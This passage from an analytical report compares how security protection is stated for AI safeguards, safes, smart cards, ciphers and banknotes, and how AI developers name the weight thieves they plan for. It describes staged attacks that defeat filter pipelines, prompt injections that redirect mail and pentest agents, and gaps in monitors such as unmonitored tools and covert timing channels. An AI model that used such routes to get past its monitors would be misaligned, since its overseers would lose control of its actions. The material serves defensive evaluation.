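where ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 1% and ρ at zero, the answer is 1 in 10,000. A correlation of just 0.1 makes it about 1 in 900. At 0.5 it is about 1 in 200, and at 1 the second layer adds nothing. Without evidence about ρ, all a vendor can guarantee is that the stack misses no more than its best layer does, here 1 in 100. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered safeguards, includes a proof of this limit and gives reasons to expect correlation, such as layers that share training data or a base model.

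Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the program.

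Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks that decide whether an AI agent's next action may go ahead. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but together they missed 5.2%. Pairing one judge with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates.

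A vendor can get close to independence by combining checks that work in different ways, but nobody was trying to evade the checks in Yang's study. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, leaving only the judge to catch it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set they had not been written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, against attackers that adapted. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, provided nearly all the protection. Alone it cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, and all seven together cut it to 2%. Each of the other six, used alone, let through between 65% and 75% of attacks. Multiplying those six rates predicts that about 14% of attacks would get through all six combined, but 57% did.

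Much of this overlap arose because some harmful requests were easy to get answered and others hard, whichever safeguard was in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any pair of safeguards failed together more often than two separate runs of the same attack succeeded together against the model with no safeguards. The cause makes no difference to the vendor's promise, because multiplying the rates is wrong either way. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 26 for the classifying model alone. A different attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past that one strong safeguard 19% of the time.

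An attacker can also attack the layers one at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with one filter on the user's request and another on the model's answer. They set the filters strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they considered too high for most products. Ordinary jailbreaks succeeded on none of the most clearly harmful requests, but a staged attack, which targeted each component separately and combined the results, succeeded on 71%. For this, the attacker had to see which component had blocked a request. An attack prepared on a different pipeline, without any earlier interaction with the target, still succeeded on 33%.

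This is why a correlation measured on ordinary traffic is poor support for a prevention claim against a targeted attacker. The attacker needs only one input that both layers miss, and he searches for it rather than trying inputs at random.

### Where a proof can support prevention

A proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has thought of, which no amount of testing can do. But it holds only under certain assumptions, which the vendor has to state in the claim.

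Certified robustness applies to classifiers, such as a filter that labels each message safe or suspicious. For a given input x, the proof establishes that no change within a distance r alters the label:

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The distance might count altered pixels in an image or replaced words in a message. If a filter labels a message suspicious and the certificate covers up to three replaced words, an attacker can't change the label to safe by replacing any three words. The proof doesn't cover replacing a fourth word or writing a new message from scratch. It also doesn't establish that the original label was right. If the filter wrongly labels a malicious message safe, the certificate guarantees only that the message will still be labeled safe after up to three replacements.

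Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. This guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. With ε at 10, the probability can change by a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee means very little, though a vendor could still truthfully advertise differential privacy. The protection also weakens when a secret appears in many records. If 50 emails mention the same merger and each email counts as one record, an ε of 0.1 becomes 5 for the merger, which allows a factor of about 150. The guarantee covers only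 training data, so it doesn't prevent a prompt injection from making a mail assistant forward the messages it reads while it works.

A proof about an agent can cover its actions without covering the behaviour of the model that proposes them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses the example of an agent that a security firm hires out to test a client's website. A contract lists which addresses the agent may contact, what it may do there, how many requests it may make and where it may send its findings. A monitor, which is a program separate from the model, checks each proposed action against the contract and the actions already taken, and allows it only if it meets all the conditions.

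Whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes, the sequence it carries out provably satisfies the contract. Before the agent acts, it has broken no rule. Each time it proposes an action, the monitor either blocks it, which changes nothing, or allows it after checking that it is within the rules, so no violation can occur at any step. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is hostile or controlled by a prompt injection. If a page on the client's site tells the agent to send its findings to a stranger's server, the agent may try, but the monitor blocks the action because the server is not on the list.

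The guarantee mainly assumes that every action passes through the monitor, correctly described, before it happens. If the agent has a tool that bypasses the monitor, the guarantee doesn't cover anything done with that tool. David and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify the core of the mathematics, but Lean can't verify that a company has connected all its tools properly. The contract itself may also be wrong, for example if someone lists an address that belongs to another firm. Nor does the proof cover information hidden in permitted messages or in their timing.

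The vendor of the mail assistant could use such a monitor to allow outgoing mail only to addresses inside the company. If all the assumptions hold, the vendor can promise that no hidden instruction will make the assistant email anyone outside the company, however many times an attacker tries. But the assistant can also look things up on the web, and a request to a permitted site could contain part of an email. To prevent this, the vendor would have to restrict what the requests may contain or remove the assistant's web access. The monitor also does not restrict what the assistant tells its own user, so it would not stop the trick with the fraudulent invoice.

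## How safes, smart cards, industrial plants and ciphers state their protection

A vendor that can't prove its mail assistant will resist every attack still has to tell buyers what protection it offers. Safe makers have long had the same problem. Anyone with good tools and enough time can open a safe, so a safe's rating specifies the tools and how long the safe should resist them. Smart cards, industrial control systems, ciphers and banknotes also face attackers who may eventually succeed. The ratings in these fields differ in the attacker they cover, the unit they use, the test behind them and what they leave out.

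### Safes: tools and minutes

ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), also known as UL 687, sorts safes into classes by the attack they have to withstand. A TL-15 safe has to withstand tools for 15 minutes. A TRTL-30 safe has to withstand tools and cutting torches for 30 minutes, and a TXTL-60X6 safe has to withstand tools, torches and explosives for 60 minutes. Testers attack the door and the body of safes in classes ending in X6, but only the door and the front face in other classes.

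The minutes are net working time, which means the clock runs only while a tool is attacking the safe and stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit, according to Dean Safe, a dealer. A real burglary would therefore take longer than the rating suggests. Two testers work on each safe, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* explains that they succeed against a TL-15 or TL-30 safe if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches right through it.

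UL, the American testing organisation behind these ratings, also tests cheaper containers, such as home gun safes, under a separate standard, UL 1037. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels. At the lowest, one technician attacks for five minutes with common hand tools. At the middle level, two technicians with carbide drills and pressure devices have ten minutes to try to make an opening of six square inches. The highest level also lasts ten minutes, so time alone does not distinguish it from the middle level, but the technicians have the most advanced tools and the container may allow an opening of at most two square inches.

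None of these ratings distinguishes a burglar who wants this particular safe from one who would have robbed any shop on the street. Fifteen minutes with a drill is the same obstacle to both, but they prepare differently. A burglar who has studied the target may know that a TL-15 rating doesn't cover the back of the safe, or may have bribed an employee for the combination.

The rating also doesn't account for whether or when someone will interrupt the burglar. If an alarm brings the police within ten minutes, a TL-15 safe will probably still be shut when they arrive, but in a building left empty all weekend, the burglar has about 60 hours. Planners of guarded sites directly compare the time a break-in takes with the time guards need to respond, while buyers of safes have to make that comparison themselves. Security Safe Store also lists a requirement that TL-15 safes weigh at least 750 pounds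 or come with anchoring instructions. Otherwise, a burglar could take the safe away and work on it undisturbed.

The same dealer says a TL-15 safe offers "a limited degree of protection" against common hand tools. Customers still buy such safes, and insurers may require a TL rating for some levels of cover, according to American Security Safes.

### Smart cards: points for effort

A thief can take a smart card home and attack it without interruption. The chip in a bank card or passport therefore has to protect its secret keys for months against an attacker who may own a laboratory. Evaluators rate such chips under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing product security. They score the effort a successful attack takes, which they call its attack potential.

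Smart card chips have their own scoring table. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, gave several reasons for this, including that attack techniques were developing extremely quickly and that powerful attacks were not necessarily costly. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) contains the current version of the table. The document was awaiting formal adoption when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published it.

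Evaluators score each attack twice. The identification score covers devising the attack and showing that it works. The exploitation score covers someone else repeating it on another card using the first attacker's instructions. ENISA calls the assumption that attackers share full instructions a worst case, since rival criminals may not help each other.

Thiebeauld (2015) scores an attack that extracts an AES key from a secure element, a chip of this type, by statistically analysing measurements taken from the chip. AES is a widely used cipher.

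| Factor | Devising the attack | Repeating it on another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26. ENISA rates 16 to 20 points as Basic, 21 to 24 as Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 as Moderate and anything higher as High. A chip with a score of 15 or less gets no rating. If this were the easiest attack the evaluators could find, they would rate the chip as resistant to attackers with Moderate attack potential. Smart card ratings define attackers by the score of the attacks they can carry out, whatever their motive.

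Six of the 26 points come from "critical" knowledge, meaning design information that the developer shows only to teams that need it. If someone published that information, the same attack would score 20 and the chip's rating would drop two bands, from Moderate to Basic, without any change to the chip. A buyer can't tell from a "Moderate" rating whether the protection rests on rare equipment or on documents that an employee could leak.

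The exploitation points depend on how easily another attacker can repeat the attack. ENISA awards none when the attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, because the instructions for the next attacker will already contain the key. If Thiebeauld's key had been a master key, the score would have been 17, which again rates only Basic.

ENISA's equipment categories give a rough idea of the money involved. Equipment with a purchase price of up to €10,000, such as a high-end graphics card, counts as standard, anything up to €200,000 as specialised, and more expensive machines as bespoke. These prices are not the cost of an attack. ENISA expects to revise the list as computing gets faster and tools get cheaper, so a chip's score can fall while the chip is in use.

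Evaluators also have limited time. A new chip takes about three person-months to test, and few evaluators will spend longer than that on an attack. They may estimate how long a slower attack would take, but they must base the estimate on measurements or analysis. To find weak spots faster, they can ask the developer for "open samples", chips on which they can run their own test software or switch off some protections. They then score the attack with and without this help and normally keep the lower result. If the developer challenges the score and the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides.

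Evaluators can also judge an attack "not practical", which gives the chip a High rating whatever the other factors. This judgment depends on how the card's issuer responds to a theft. Suppose extracting the key takes a week. If the key works for only one card and the issuer blocks it within days of the owner reporting the loss, the thief gets nothing. But an attack that takes a year could still be worthwhile if the key opens the whole system, ENISA notes. Like the label on a safe, the points table leaves out the response to a theft, but this rule lets evaluators take it into account.

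### Industrial plants: levels of attacker

The standard for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as valves and turbines, takes a different approach. IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the attacker at each. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) summarises them:

| Level | Attacker | Requirements for a component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | 50 |
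| 2 | Intentional attack with low resources, generic skills and low motivation | 93 |
| 3 | Intentional attack with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation | 116 |
| 4 | Attack with extended resources and high motivation | 122 |

At level 1, all the operators on a shift can share one account, and a remote session may stay open indefinitely. At level 2, the component must be able to identify each person and end remote sessions, for example after a period of inactivity. ISASecure argues that every off-the-shelf component should meet level 2. It runs a certification programme and so has an interest in stricter requirements, but the definitions support its argument, since level 1 doesn't cover anyone who intends to do harm.

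Each level pairs a motivation with an amount of resources, so a well-funded crime group that moves on when a plant resists would fit level 2 by motivation and level 4 by resources. Manufacturers resolve this ambiguity differently, and a plant owner who asks two suppliers for level 3 may be told about different attackers. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* lists activists and terrorists at level 3 and nation states at level 4. PLCnext, an automation platform, places experts who want a profit at level 3. Its level 2 covers attackers who use automated tools against a wide range of plants and know little about any one of them, which is close to the definition of an opportunistic attacker.

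To reach a level, a component needs the functions the standard requires at that level. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the standard about whole systems, sets only functional requirements and lets designers decide how to meet them. Another part of the series uses these requirements as a checklist. The levels are therefore easy to compare between products, but they include no estimate of the hours or money an attack would take. Nor does the number of requirements added at each step show how hard that step is to defend. In ISASecure's figures, the step from carelessness to a simple deliberate attack adds 43 requirements, while the last step, from a moderately funded attacker to one with extended resources, adds six.

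The standard distinguishes three security levels, which would also be useful elsewhere. The owner of a plant sets a target level, each product has a capability level, and the finished system has an achieved level. A system can fall short because an installer configured a capable component badly, and designers can make up for a weak component with protection elsewhere in the system. An AI vendor that tests a model with every filter on and then sells it with half of them off has measured the capability level, not the level its customers achieve.

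### Ciphers: bits of work

A cipher's security strength is stated in bits. A strength of k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k operations, where one operation might be trying one key. The attacker is anyone with enough computing power to do this, and cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about the design except the key. NIST, the US standards institute, uses security strength to decide which ciphers and key lengths the US government may use.

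For AES with a 128-bit key, trying every key takes 2^128 operations, or about 3.4 × 10^38. On average the attacker finds the right one halfway through. Suppose a machine could try 10^18 keys a second. It would need

2^127 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 seconds

which is more than 5 trillion years, or nearly 400 times the age of the universe. With a million such machines, the search would still take about 5 million years. If 10^18 trials cost one dollar, the average bill would be more than a million times the world's annual economic output.

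Formally, a cipher's security claim states how much work an attack would take, like the minutes in a safe's rating. Somebody who kept trying keys would eventually find the right one. But no attacker can do that much work, so people reasonably treat the claim as a promise of prevention. It doesn't depend on an alarm or a guard, because it already allows for an attacker who records an encrypted message and works on it unnoticed for decades.

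Shorter keys have been broken. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key for the older cipher DES in under three days. The imaginary machine above would take less than a tenth of a second. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, so cryptographers could respond to faster computers by choosing longer keys. They also leave a wide margin. NIST plans to stop accepting 112-bit strength for new protection after 2030, although the imaginary machine would still need about 80 million years to find a key of that strength.

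No laboratory can test a claim of this size by carrying out the attack. The claim rests instead on years of public study, in which many skilled people have failed to find a method much faster than trying the keys. Where a faster method exists, the strength is lower than the length of the key. NIST counts a 2,048-bit key for RSA, another widely used cipher, as only 112 bits of strength, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of guessing the key. The discovery of a faster attack could suddenly reduce any of these figures.

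The number also leaves out everything around the cipher, such as the chip that runs it. Thiebeauld's attack extracts an AES key from a chip in less than a month. It uses measurements of the chip while it works, so it doesn't need to search through the keys or break the mathematics of AES.

### Banknotes: a feature for each counterfeiter

Banknote issuers face very different attackers at once. The US National Academies sorted counterfeiters into classes, from casual to state-sponsored, and matched different security features to them.

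A casual counterfeiter may have only a scanner and a printer, which can't reproduce ink that changes colour when a banknote is tilted. Some image software also blocks pictures of banknotes. Professional criminals with printing presses can often imitate such features well enough to fool a busy cashier, so an issuer needs materials that are hard to buy or make, such as special paper with a thread inside it. A state may have equipment as good as the issuer's. The best remaining defence is then often a hidden feature that only the central bank's machines check, after the note has passed through many hands.

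Colour-changing ink largely prevents a home printer from producing a convincing banknote. The hidden feature only helps the central bank find a state's forgeries, and doesn't stop the state from printing or spending them. The kind of protection a banknote offers therefore depends on who is copying it. Apple similarly offers Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting for the few people who face targeted spyware.

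Central banks commonly count the counterfeits they find per million genuine banknotes. Unlike a laboratory test of the paper, this measures how well the whole system of protection works in practice, including how attentive shopkeepers are. The count leaves out undetected forgeries, which are likely to be the best ones.

### How AI safeguards differ

A rating is easiest to rely on when the product stays as it was in the test, everyone uses the same test, attackers' tools change slowly, and breaking one unit doesn't break the rest. Safes nearly meet all four conditions. The other four fields each fail to meet at least one, and hosted AI safeguards largely fail to meet any.

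| | Does the design stay fixed? | Is there a standard test? | Do the tools stay the same? | Can others reuse an attack cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Timed attack with listed tools | Largely | No, each safe takes fresh work |
| Smart card | Usually | Laboratory attack and points table | No, but evaluators revise the table | Only if cards share a secret |
| Industrial component | No, suppliers patch it | Checklist of functions | No | Often, if the flaw is in software |
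| Cipher | Yes | Long public study | No, but longer keys can make up for it | Only if the cipher itself has a flaw |
| Banknote | For years at a time | Checks on notes in circulation | No, printers improve | No, each note needs printing and passing |
| Hosted AI safeguard | No, the vendor can change it any day | Several tests that disagree | No, attackers use AI too | Usually, until the vendor blocks it |

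A safe with a weak hinge stays weak until the owner replaces it, while the operator of a hosted assistant can block a new injection for all users the same day. But an update can also remove protection that a test measured the week before. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, sees a similar difficulty in extending smart card scoring to connected products. Developers patch these products regularly and attackers mostly reach them remotely, whereas many smart cards never get an update.

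A model with published weights is closer to a stolen safe. The attacker has a copy that will never change and can work on it for as long as necessary without risking an account ban. A rating that relies on the vendor responding quickly does not apply to such a copy.

AI security testing has no standard as settled as the list of tools for a TL-15 safe. Even Gray Swan's competition and benchmark gave very different attack success rates against the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Safe ratings would have the same problem if one laboratory tested with crowbars, another tested with torches, and both reported "burglary resistance". An agreed test would help buyers, but testers would have to keep revising it. Although a ten-year-old drill is still a reasonable test of a steel door, results from last year's attack program may be poor evidence of how a model would hold up against attackers who now have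 something like GPT-Red, the model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections.

How easily an attack can be copied matters most. A burglar who learns where to drill still has to drill the next safe, but a jailbreak is often just text that someone can paste into a chat without any of its inventor's skill. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" for connected devices, where breaking one device may matter little unless it makes the others easy to break.

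Suppose evaluators use the smart card table to score a universal jailbreak. An expert finds it after more than a month of work with specialised equipment and public information, which earns 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. A layman can then repeat it in a few minutes on an ordinary computer, which adds only 2 points. The total is 15, too low for the safeguard to get a rating, even though the jailbreak was hard to find.

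If the operator's bans forced the expert to use more than 100 accounts, and an evaluator counted each account as a sample, the score would rise to 18, or Basic. An evaluator could also use the table for ordinary products, which has no separate score for repeating an attack. GlobalPlatform's comparison shows that this table gives up to 19 points for elapsed time alone, so a jailbreak that took more than six months to find would score high even if many people could copy it the next day.

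Neither result fully accounts for how a hosted system can respond, because the vendor may block the jailbreak before many people have used it, much as a bank blocks a stolen card. ENISA's rule about attacks that are not practical covers part of this, but only when the vendor responds before the attacker can profit, and someone who needs a single answer from a chat assistant has finished within minutes.

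### Which forms of rating can transfer

The cipher's form of claim transfers worst to AI. It requires that an attack take more computation than any attacker has, and good reason to think there is no shortcut. A vendor's calculation that guessing a working jailbreak at random would take billions of years would mean little, because attackers don't guess at random, and adaptive attacks have found shortcuts past most of the defences that researchers have tested. Nobody has found a setting in a language model that doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the user, as an extra key bit does in a cipher. AI vendors can still borrow the cryptographers' habit of assuming that the attacker knows the design. A filter that is safe only while its workings stay secret has the same problem as the chip that dropped from Moderate to Basic.

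The levels for industrial plants are a convenient way to say whom a product is for, and people who protect model weights already use a similar scale. The checklist behind the levels is a poor guide to AI safeguards. Six of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did little on their own, yet all seven would have counted as present on a checklist. The checklist could still support narrower claims that an auditor can confirm by looking, such as that an assistant logs every tool it uses.

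A vendor could follow the example of banknotes and make a separate promise about each class of attacker. The mail assistant might stop nearly all injections copied from the web, while the operator promises only to notice a skilled attacker's successes. Those successes are harder to count than forged notes, which tend to pass sooner or later through a central bank, where a machine can examine them. A stolen email or a dangerous answer need not come back to the vendor.

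Safes and smart cards offer the best model for a claim about how much work an attack takes. The safe's label specifies the tools, the working time and what counts as success, and the smart card's rating scores the first successful attack separately from repeats. A vendor should publish the individual factors and leave out the total, which would hide the difference between a month of expert work and a minute of copying. In a hypothetical report on the mail assistant, the vendor might state that two skilled testers who knew how the filter worked, and had a named set of attack tools, needed 60 hours of net working time to get one email out of the version on sale on 1 October. The vendor would add that an unskilled person with the testers' text could repeat the theft in two minutes, and that the operator took three days to block it. A buyer could then see that the 60 hours apply only to the first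 attacker, and that anyone with the text could steal email for the next three days.

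## How AI developers and regulators name the attackers they plan for

AI companies rarely publish how many hours it takes to break their safeguards, but several name the attackers they protect their model weights against. Filters and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, and the owner can't take it back.

### RAND's five classes of operation

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report sorts possible thefts into five classes and defines a security level (SL) to defend against each.

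| Level | Operations it is meant to thwart | Examples | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; skilled hackers who try the same attack on everyone | "can likely thwart" |
| SL2 | Professional attempts with moderate effort or no particular target | Individual professionals; capable groups on a low-priority job | "can likely thwart most" |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | "can likely thwart" |
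| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | "can likely thwart most" |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that matter most to the strongest states | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

RAND's classes describe operations rather than organisations. A strong state's routine spying belongs to the fourth class, and the few operations it cares about most belong to the fifth. A capable hacker group falls in the second class as long as it isn't trying very hard to get into one particular company. The scale therefore combines an attacker's persistence with its resources. This works well for describing a state that wants one developer's weights and has plenty of both, but less well for a rich crime group that will move on if the target resists.

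Insiders are also hard to place in these attacker classes, because an angry employee may have the necessary access but no money or special skill. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

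RAND's wording is a hedged claim of prevention, because a system that can "likely" thwart an attack may fail once and still fit the description. RAND doesn't attach a number to "likely" or say how many attempts it allows for. If it means a 90% chance of stopping one operation, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five independent operations of the same kind succeeds. The SL5 wording is weaker still, because it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system works.

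### The evidence behind the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and taking over a building by military force. Nearly all of them have been used before, though not necessarily against an AI company. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Each rating is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection.

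RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers rated above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks rated 1 for the three lower classes but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals and insiders could reasonably ignore them. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation to account for measures that depend on each other and the need for backup layers.

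The link between each level's measures and the attackers they are meant to thwart rests on expert judgement, because RAND didn't build a system to each level and attack it. RAND describes its lists of measures as an informative starting point, not a complete standard. A developer that has put every SL3 measure in place has some evidence that it can thwart a crime syndicate, but hasn't demonstrated it.

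This evidence is much better for the lowest security levels than for the highest. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and had minor disagreements about the details of SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights must be limited to a number of people in the low tens. Some insisted on this, and others considered it unnecessary or unworkable.

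More data might not settle these arguments soon. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. If they are right, a threat estimate based on published cases would be too low, but outsiders can't check what the experts know. RAND also assumed that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. A company's weights would be much harder to protect if its own government used its power to break in.

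The levels quickly become more demanding. At SL2, a company mostly applies ordinary good practice throughout, such as keeping the weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company needs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. These layers must also be independent, which vendors of AI safeguards have found hard to achieve. At SL4, the company also builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone.

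RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach that level.

### What the SL5 draft adds

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft dated March 2026. The acknowledgements include, among others, the security chiefs of OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but being listed there doesn't mean they endorse the whole document.

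The draft describes its attacker more precisely than RAND's one-line definition of SL5 does. The defender should expect an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and access that the state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage.

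The main requirements are about separation:

- The company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world.
- Inside that network, the weights sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run.
- A physical limit on the data leaving an enclave prevents anyone from sending out the weights quickly.
- The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding, double-door entrances and no wireless devices.
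- Only people with the highest of five clearances may enter these areas unescorted, and never alone.
- The AI chips have to protect the model even after an attacker has taken over the computer they are plugged into.

The limit on outgoing data shows how one measure can support several kinds of claim. RAND estimated that a leading model's weights take up terabytes. As an invented example, if a model takes up 2 terabytes and the connection carries at most 100 kilobytes a second, sending out a full copy would take

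2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^5 = 2 × 10^7 seconds

or about 230 days. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to keep the weights in even if other measures fail, which makes it a containment claim. It also gives the company months in which to notice the transfer. But it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. The draft in fact requires staff to use encrypted disks for transfers too large for the connection, so it also requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights.

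The draft's rules for buildings combine delay with detection. They specify layers of fences and controlled areas to raise the chance of spotting an intruder early, and guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. The draft makes response time part of the design, whereas buyers of safes have to work out for themselves whether help will arrive in time.

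Thiergart and colleagues still claim overall only that such a system "could plausibly thwart" the attacker. They don't give a probability of detection or a minimum time for a theft, so the draft as a whole makes no testable claim about detection or how much effort a theft would take. It is an early version, limited to measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

The draft also identifies problems that money alone may not solve. Nobody knows whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether links between distant data centres can be secured against a state. If the links can't be secured, training one model across several sites may become impractical. There is also no reliable way to detect data doctored to corrupt a model. The draft still requires companies to quarantine and screen all outside data, but acknowledges that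 the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

The draft also covers research secrets, which are harder to confine than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to research secrets and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. An employee can give away some of these secrets in a brief conversation, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect them.

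### Anthropic's list of attackers, and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect that May, is unusually explicit about which attackers it plans for. The policy used "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, which are sets of protections that get stricter as models become more dangerous. For the lower level, ASL-2, Anthropic required security that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is almost the same as RAND's wording for SL2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons such as biological ones. For these models, Anthropic said it would check that its measures left it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed those attackers.

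Anthropic's security promise covered attacks by politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, as well as state-sponsored programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-like resources that could build new attacks on previously unknown software flaws. The promise could therefore cover an intelligence agency's scan of the whole internet for weak systems but not the same agency's targeted attack on Claude.

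A footnote removed most of the protection against employees. Anthropic promised robust controls only against "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had such access or could request it temporarily. "Sophisticated" usually means clever or well trained, but this definition included an average engineer with the right permissions. A reader who saw "internal employees" in the main text could easily have assumed that the promise covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

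The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, calls the broader exclusion "a minor revision". It said that the weapons scenarios it feared involve many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a reasonable argument about how many people would misuse a model, but it is less convincing about the severity of a single theft, since one thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model.

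In the same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of the standard, for Claude Opus 4. It described the aims as making models harder to misuse and "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained". Those words alone could mean protection from everybody, so a buyer had to read the policy, including its footnote, to learn which attackers Anthropic had excluded.

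Anthropic says its original scaling policy rested on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards for a model that passed a capability threshold. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer lists attackers in and out of scope. Instead, it describes, for each capability threshold, whose misuse or theft a developer should be able to argue against.

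For models that help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, the recommendation covers individuals and fairly small teams, and the suggested security for model weights is protection against opportunistic theft. Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the recommendation, but says it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

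The next threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. For these models, Anthropic recommends protection against well-resourced teams, with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. As Anthropic defined it in 2025, ASL-3 did not cover attacks by states that target the company, which SL4 is meant to stop. Under its plan, Anthropic could adopt stronger security but isn't committed to doing so.

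For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's recommendation covers all users, "including those backed by top-tier states", and malicious insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4. RAND defines SL4 as protection against a state's standard operations and SL5 as protection against its top-priority ones, and Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 with exactly this kind of company in mind. Either Anthropic expects less than a top-priority effort from the strongest states, or SL4 is too low for the attackers the recommendation names.

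Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic bases the required security level on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. Parties to such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. If all the strongest states joined, SL4 might be enough, but Anthropic's promise would then depend on a political agreement that no developer controls.

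### Other developers

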